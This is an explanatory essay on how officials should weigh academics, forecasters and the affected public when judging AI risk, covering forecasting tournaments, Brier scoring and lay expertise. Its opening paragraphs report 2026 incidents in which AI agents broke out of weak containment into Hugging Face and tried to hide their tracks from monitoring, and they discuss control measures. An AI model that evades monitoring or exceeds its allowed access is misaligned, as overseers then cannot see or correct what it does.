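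In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) described their lessons from the year in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others. Few people in this debate publish such a list of their own mistakes, and Kapoor and Narayanan's willingness to do so is a good reason to take them seriously.

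But they have not changed sides. They agree with cybersecurity specialists that OpenAI failed to contain its agents properly and that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They would spend extra money on "control" (restrictions and monitoring that work even when a model misbehaves) before "alignment" (attempts to give a model the right goals). They think the incidents support their view that problems will be visible early, since the agents hid their tracks badly and did little serious harm.

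That last inference is weaker than the rest, because nobody would have counted any agents that hid their activity well. Bengio, discussing much the same events, stresses that the agents tried to avoid detection, while Kapoor and Narayanan stress that they failed. Which matters more depends on whether the next models get better at hiding faster than monitoring improves.

Their September essay came before the autumn's proofs in mathematics. The proofs fit their framework better than one might expect, because a computer can check a proof, and a theorem needs no factory, customer or regulator. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI from the speed and scale of the change. A defender of normal technology can now concede a lot about direction and still argue about speed. AI research is the hard case for that defence, because computers can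 test many of its results too.

### Whose risks get studied

A third group of academics objects to the question that experts are asked. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, argued that technologists should not decide by themselves which risks count. If a government asks a panel only about extinction, the panel could answer perfectly without mentioning an automated system that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. Money, staff and laws would then go toward preventing extinction and would not help the people who lost their benefits.

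Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, said in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that company leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that they can escape liability under existing laws. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

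Many critics add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues test this claim and find it weak. The argument relies partly on the idea that such talk drives investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also haven't been the only ones raising the alarm, since many academics signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this danger, but the reasoning is easy to check. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, found widespread concern.

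Lazar and Nelson's argument still holds despite all this, because it doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. An honest physicist who chairs a panel will still tend to choose questions that interest physicists.

The claim that the systems are mostly hype has held up much worse. Bender and colleagues published their reply to the "hype hurricane" before the autumn's mathematical results. Gebru's emphasis had not changed when she gave another interview in November, a month after OpenAI's 722 papers. According to Duran's (2026) summary in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she explains what language models "actually are" and says that AI data centres aren't really necessary. An official should not rely on this group to predict what AI will be able to do.

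Progress on hard problems doesn't settle the critics' complaint about unreliability, since a model can prove a famous theorem and still mishandle a benefits claim. In February, Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may always fail at the same tenth of its tasks, so its owner can avoid giving it those. But if it may fail at any task one time in ten, its owner can't safely let it do anything important unsupervised.

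The three camps come surprisingly close to agreeing on liability. Bengio wants compulsory liability insurance, Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and Gebru accuses the companies of dodging the liability they already have. By Goldman's reasoning, this agreement counts for more than the same number of endorsements from one camp, because these people disagree about almost everything else and don't tend to follow one another.

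### Who chooses to study the danger

Independence from industry does not stop academic opinion on AI risk from being skewed by self-selection, because people who study a danger have usually decided that it is worth studying. Suppose 1,000 scientists hear the argument for catastrophe and 100 find it convincing. Half of those 100 go to work on AI safety, along with 1% of the other 900. The new field then has 59 members, and 85% of them believe in the danger, although 90% of the scientists who heard the argument were unconvinced. This selection would produce the same majority whether the argument was right or wrong.

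The people who stayed out of the field are no better at judging the argument, because many of them never looked at it closely. Swoboda and colleagues also found that sceptics make their case mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and hardly ever in scholarly papers. An official who reads only the journals will therefore come across far more worried academics than sceptical ones.

Field's survey shows this on a small scale. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Their beliefs formed two clusters. The "controllable tool" cluster was the set of linked sceptical views described earlier. Respondents in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

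Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, so the 77% figure is a poor measure of how worried the respondents are.

The survey is best known for its findings about what respondents knew. It found that 70% of academics were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, an even higher share than in the whole sample. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. For example, 41% of those who knew little about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well.

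Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the data only weakly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated is 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The two clusters are correlations between beliefs, which could arise even if experts differed only along a single scale from relaxed to worried, rather than being of two kinds. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The safety group was recruited largely from one fellowship and seems to have had only seven people, since every average Field reports for it is a multiple of one-seventh. All the answers predate this year's incidents.

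In a small experiment, Field had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, including one by Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved. This counts against the idea that sceptics just need better information, because if they did, reading the arguments should have changed some minds. The result isn't decisive, since the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people got past it.

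A sceptic who is unfamiliar with the ideas behind AI risk is not necessarily wrong, just as astronomers can be right to reject astrology without having studied it. Someone who thinks AI systems will never have goals of their own has little reason to learn what goal-seeking systems would do, so their scepticism may explain their unfamiliarity. But astronomers can say what is wrong with astrology, so an official can reasonably ask a sceptic which step of the argument for catastrophe fails, and ask a worried expert what evidence would make them less worried. Advice from someone who cannot answer is much less useful to the official.

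### What outsiders can study

The usual objection to academics is that they can't see or afford the systems they talk about. They plainly can't afford them. The American task force that designed a shared computing resource for researchers asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Google plans to spend more than 400 times that resource's yearly cost on AI this year. A pilot of the resource has given researchers computing time since 2024, but no one will train a frontier model on it.

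A lot of useful work doesn't require privileged access to AI companies' systems. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs through three companies' commercial face-analysis products. The products misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean verified the Riemann proof from the published files, without needing access to Claude. Academics can also download "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and study their internal workings, though these models usually trail the best private ones.

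Outsiders who want to test private models depend on schemes that are mostly small or voluntary. In 2025 OpenAI's researcher programme offered up to $1,000 in credits for using its models, which pays for a modest experiment but gives no view of the models' internals. Stephen Casper and colleagues explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that someone who sees only a model's answers may miss failures that examining its internal workings or training data would reveal. Researchers who test for dangerous behaviour may also break a company's terms of use and lose their accounts. In 2024 Kapoor and others proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who do such work in good faith.

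The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give suitable independent evaluators free access to models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them. But signing is voluntary, Meta has refused to sign, and developers judge which evaluators are suitable. Access begins only after a model is on the market, while the worst incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own testing. Since August, the European Commission has been able to order an evaluation of a model sold in the EU and appoint independent experts to carry it out, so an academic it chose would not need the developer's invitation.

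## The case for forecasters with a track record

Superforecasters usually have no access to unreleased models and no training in machine learning. But they can offer a government a long list of dated predictions that someone else has scored, which few engineers or professors have.

### Tetlock's disappointing experts

The idea of choosing advisers this way comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. Their credentials gave no clue about who was right. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 political and economic experts, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. On average the experts did only slightly better than chance. Specialists did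 no better on their own subject than well-read people from other fields, and both did worse than a crude rule of predicting that recent trends would continue.

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a four-year contest to find out whether anyone could forecast better. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers, which won easily and outdid professional intelligence analysts, as *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts. Tetlock and Mellers picked out the top 2% of their volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams to question one another's reasoning. Some of that 2% had surely been lucky, but Mellers and colleagues found that the group stayed ahead in later years, which luck can't explain. The superforecasters stood out less for their subject knowledge than for expecting surprises, changing their minds when the facts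 changed, and regularly seeing their own scores, which most pundits never do.

### How to score a forecast

Tournaments usually use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each event, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all events:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

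Here p is the forecast, o is the outcome (1 or 0) and N is the number of events. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. Take two imaginary forecasters and three imaginary events:

| Event | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab releases a new model by June | Happened | 70%, scores 0.09 | 95%, scores 0.0025 |
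| A court blocks the release | Did not happen | 20%, scores 0.04 | 5%, scores 0.0025 |
| Parliament passes an AI law this year | Did not happen | 30%, scores 0.09 | 90%, scores 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.073 | 0.272 |

The bold forecaster was nearly perfect twice and still finished behind someone who says 50% to everything, because the score punishes confident mistakes heavily. It also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the score they should expect is

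q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what they report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction worsens their expected score.

Pooling forecasts helps as well. Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities gives 82.5%, 12.5% and 60%, which score 0.135. That is worse than the cautious forecaster but better than the 0.173 that the two score on average, and an official seldom knows in advance which forecaster is the good one. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives pooled scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for ordinary forecasters. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so figures from different contests aren't always comparable.)

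These results generalise only to a limited extent. Superforecasters come from a pool of people who liked forecasting enough to volunteer. Tournament organisers also choose questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date, which is rarely true of ministers' questions about AI.

### A tournament about human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought superforecasters and domain experts together to forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The experts' subjects included AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

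According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, let them argue, and collected individual forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

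Nobody can reward a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100. For questions about the years after 2030, the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and scored better the closer they came. It also gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

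| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The 3% figure is the median forecast of just 29 AI specialists, so it doesn't represent all 80 experts. The 0.38% figure comes from 88 superforecasters.

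Superforecasters' doubts that such powerful AI would arrive explain only part of the eightfold gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could do all human work, or would transform the world as much as if they could. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so most of the gap remained. The groups were closer on what to do, since both would have given AI the largest share of any extra money or researchers for reducing such risks.

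The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of the danger. This may support the sceptics less than it appears to. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, with whom they may have spent years discussing forecasts. The two groups predicted experts' views about equally well.

### Why nobody changed their mind

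Participants argued for four months, with money offered for persuading others, but neither side changed its views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that suits them when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

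Participants offered more mundane explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They had debated in comment threads, mostly with strangers under anonymous usernames, and one recalled waiting over a week for replies, by which time interest in the question had faded. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The institute reports that a later project brought together concerned experts and sceptics who started even further apart, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%.

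The comments also raise two doubts about the numbers. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long promoted concern about AI risk. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the tournament had not tested this.

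### What had happened by 2025

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* is the institute's analysis of the 38 tournament questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public.

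Superforecasters and experts both greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Four of the questions covered three standard tests of AI models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Under the Brier formula, where lower is better, giving 9.7% to something that happens scores 0.82 and giving 24.6% scores 0.57. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

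On climate technology, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much machinery would be built to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and experts were again further off. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both subjects. That helped their accuracy where technology moved slowly and hurt it where technology moved fast, which may be why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

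Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Tetlock's experts had lost to the same kind of rule decades earlier. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to narrowly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. An official who wants to know how good AI will be next year should therefore have someone extend the current trend first, then ask forecasters why it might change.

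These results deserve some extra trust because the institute that published them exists to promote forecasting, yet it reported that its best-known forecasters had no overall advantage and had done worst on AI.

### From short questions to extinction

To prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, an official has to assume that people who are good at predicting the next two or three years are also good at judging the risk of extinction by 2100. If so, the tournament participants who scored best on the 38 short-run questions should have leaned toward one view of the long-run danger. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of every long-run risk it examined, and none was statistically significant.

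This limits the case for superforecasters as advisers on catastrophe. The reason to listen to them is their forecasting scores, but people with equally good scores disagreed about AI risk as much as everyone else did. The 0.38% estimate may still be right, but nobody can defend it by citing the forecasters' track record.

The analysis could have missed a weak relationship, because everyone in the tournament was fairly able and 38 questions separate individuals only roughly. But other evidence points the same way. Before the laboratory trial with novices described earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its 77 forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the 15 who best predicted the trial's results. That difference is small compared with the spread of answers, the middle half of which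 ran from 0.005% to 1%.

Waiting won't help much either. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecaster who gave a 3% chance of extinction by then will have a Brier score of 0.0009 on that question, and one who gave 0.38% will have about 0.00001. Both scores are nearly perfect. Survival is 97% likely on the first view and 99.62% likely on the second, so by Goldman's method, seeing humanity survive would multiply the odds in favour of the second view by only 1.03.

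### A panel that answers every month

The tournament collected its last forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Since June 2025 the institute has questioned a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Tetlock co-wrote the paper with, among others, Arvind Narayanan, whose view of AI as a normal technology came up earlier.

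In 2025 the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4%, and to use 7% of the country's electricity. The experts disagreed widely, but economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy people gave much the same spread of answers. Superforecasters mostly agreed with them but expected slightly less progress. A government that balances a committee between economists and engineers may therefore get less variety of opinion about AI's progress than it hopes.

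Between summer 2025 and April–May 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On a ten-point scale where electricity counts as an 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that "artificial general intelligence" exists. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If it comes, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

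The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the expert panel surveyed in May and June put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 12% by 2100 in answer to much the same question. The estimate fell even though AI had become far more capable in between, most likely because the panel recruits from many more fields than the tournament's AI group did. Reported expert opinion depends a good deal on who chooses the experts.

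The answers also depended on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's risk of catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Superforecasters gave a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a 70% chance of happening by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

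### The question that went wrong

The panel's most quoted early result was a mistake. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. In November 2025 a critic published *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), which included the question as the experts had seen it. Experts were asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030, so their answers were estimates of a share of people, which can differ a lot from the probability of the scenario.

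Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and believes that 90% of the panel will predict it if it is coming and 10% will predict it if it isn't. The expert should then expect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of the panel to predict rapid progress, which is higher than the expert's own estimate of 20%. The gap would be larger if the expert thought the panel was less accurate.

The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It had a good reason to ask such an odd question, since someone has to score the answers in 2030, when people may still disagree about how rapid progress has been. But at least one respondent admitted answering the simpler question, and we can't tell from the corrected report how many others did. The rest of the survey doesn't depend on this question, but it was one of the few about AI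 progress as a whole, and an official who quoted the 23% before the correction would have misreported what the experts said.

### The panel and the Millennium Prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous unsolved problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one of them by 2040. The median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

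It took a year. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and that around 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stressed that the paper describes itself as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. That doesn't affect the forecast, because the question counted substantial help. The Riemann hypothesis was also on the prize list, so AI has now met the condition twice.

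The median expert did reasonably well on the question as asked, scoring 0.16 for giving 60% to an event that happened. Anyone in the bottom quarter scored 0.49 or worse. The experts' forecast of the timing is harder to excuse. According to the news site Aigazine, they gave only a 20% chance of the event happening by 2030, which is about 4% for the first year if spread evenly.

One surprise can't prove that a panel is badly calibrated. Events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, and the panel has answered dozens of questions, so people will remember the most dramatic miss. But the surprise should change an official's view somewhat. Suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that the panel judges AI's progress in mathematics well, and a 50% chance that it greatly underestimates that progress and the true chance in the first year was 20%. The event is five times as likely if the panel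 underestimates progress, so the official's confidence that it does should rise from 50% to 83%. The surprise is only very weak evidence about whether the panel is wrong about jobs or catastrophe.

Other forecasts from the panel missed in the same direction. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems. In April 2026 the experts predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

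Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on it by 2030, and AI reached 94% by September 2026. In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and lab leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who sits on the panel, is known for arguing that powerful AI may come soon, so the conclusion fits his existing view, but he also lists his own forecasts that were too slow.

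These misses are correlated. If AI as a whole improves faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, programming and software tasks all fail together, so the four misses count as perhaps one and a half. Todd also agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### The forecasters who kept up

A less famous group did better. At the turn of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited readers to predict the year ahead, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, helped score the 421 participants. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine learning research they predicted 1.1, and the result was 1.13. They were too high on one programming test (they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (they predicted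 62% and the result was 82%).

The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. They expected the public to become more worried about technology than it did.

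Few of these people were superforecasters. Most were fairly new to AI work, half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 scored very slightly worse than those who expected them later, so the results don't support the idea that worried enthusiasts make the best forecasters. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over a short period didn't show whose picture of the longer future was right. The group as a whole seems to have been familiar with a fast trend and willing to believe it would continue for another year.

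### Forecasts that survive a wrong date

As noted earlier, respondents in the institute's 2025 study of AI and epidemics expected certain capabilities years too late. But the study also suggests a better way to use forecasters. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic, and then to estimate it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The two groups gave similar answers.

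Once AI had matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test, the forecast of the date was no longer useful, but an official could still use the conditional forecast by replacing the median expert's 0.3% with the 1.5% that assumed such a capability. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A minister can act on that difference without assuming that either figure is exact.

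When the institute asked another group about a similar outbreak later in 2025, after AI had passed the virology test, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The groups had different members and the second question was slightly broader, so the match may be a coincidence. But it could also mean that people overstate how much a hypothetical capability would worry them.

That second group also produced the best recent evidence for Tetlock's original point. Its 17 virologists expected 40% of novices with AI and 30% of those without it to succeed in the laboratory trial. The superforecasters expected 16% and 8%, much closer to the actual 5% and 7%. With so few virologists, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the people who knew laboratory work best made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

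### When the forecaster is an AI

If a good track record is a reason to consult a forecaster, it is becoming a reason to consult AI models too. In October 2025 superforecasters still led the best models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, so the models have only caught up with how well people forecast then. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but it is right about the date. A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem. In its summer 2026 round, ten professional forecasters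 beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Models are cheap to consult and can answer question after question, so a ministry that could not afford a team of superforecasters can now have something close to one. In September the institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading models on catastrophic risk. The median was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the expert panel's figure, and the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how the models' accuracy declines on questions unlike those they were scored on. Nobody has worked this out for human superforecasters either, though they have been forecasting for 15 years.

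## The case for the affected public

Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not settle how much risk a government's people should have to bear. Most people have never trained a model, published research on AI or entered a forecasting tournament, but there are two good reasons to listen to them. They sometimes know things that experts miss, and they are entitled to a say over risks that others impose on them, whatever they know.

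Officials can ask people the wrong questions if they confuse having useful knowledge with having a right to a say. People with useful knowledge should help establish the facts. A right to a say entitles people to help decide what to do about those facts, but it doesn't make them good judges of what an AI model can do.

### What the sheep farmers knew

The Cumbrian sheep farmers whom Collins and Evans credited with expertise are the standard example of people who knew things the experts missed. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto their hills. Officials first said this would have no effect, then banned the movement and slaughter of sheep for three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely.

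Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), describes the advice that followed. Scientists told farmers to keep their lambs longer on the valley pastures, where the grass was cleaner. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said the lambs would turn it into a desert within days. Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in to see whether it helped. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

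But scientists, rather than the farmers, discovered the biggest mistake. Their three-week prediction relied on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. Scientists realised this only over the next two years, as the readings stayed high. Some ecologists told Wynne they had known all along and had warned the government. If so, the officials had overlooked other scientists' knowledge as well as the farmers'.

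Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious fire in 1957 and a long history of secrecy. Scientists insisted that the mix of caesium isotopes showed it came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right without knowing any radiochemistry. They had judged the authorities by their track record, which is the test Goldman favours most.

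Change came slowly. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, recounts how farmers began helping the monitoring teams measure their sheep and discussing the results with them. The farmers came to trust local scientists who were open about uncertainty, but never the ministry in London. In 1997 radiation experts consulted farmers and other groups about alternatives to the controls, such as dosing sheep with a pigment that reduces the caesium they absorb. The farmers or other groups rejected many of these alternatives.

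The restrictions ended only in 2012, after 26 years. By then the Food Standards Agency had stopped relying on a fixed limit for caesium in meat and had estimated the radiation dose people would get from eating it. Even heavy consumers would get at most about a fifth of the usual yearly dose limit. So the farmers' help made the controls more bearable, but ending them took a new expert assessment.

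### What the AIDS activists knew

AIDS activists in the United States had more influence, and got it faster. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, studied those who tried to change how researchers tested new drugs. Researchers wanted clean data, so they often excluded patients who had taken other medicines. The activists knew that some patients responded by lying about their history to get into a trial, and that others secretly took extra drugs once they were in it. The rules were therefore making the data less reliable.

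Terry Sutton, an activist at risk of going blind, could not join a trial of a drug for his condition because he had already taken a different one. His roommate put off early treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. A statistician looking only at the trial's records would not have known about people like the roommate.

The activists also learned the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers was so bad that a medical student would have been punished for it, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor. It helped that some trial specialists already thought the rules were too strict, so the activists could take a side in an existing argument.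 Their ability to bring more than 1,000 protesters to a government agency also helped.

Researchers widened the entry criteria, recruited more varied patients and let them take other medicines during trials. Activists gained full voting seats on the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. But the leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one activist later said that she had represented activists and never people with AIDS. Some leaders also moved back towards stricter trials as they learned more, and other activists accused them of losing touch.

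In AI, the people most like these farmers and patients are those who already live or work with AI systems. A benefits claimant or an emergency call handler may know how a system fails in daily use before its developer does. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, though, so such experience is little help in judging how likely one is, but it can be more help in judging how bad one would be. A nurse, for example, may know better than any AI researcher how long a ward could cope if a cyberattack shut down its computers.

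### Rudner, Douglas and the cost of being wrong

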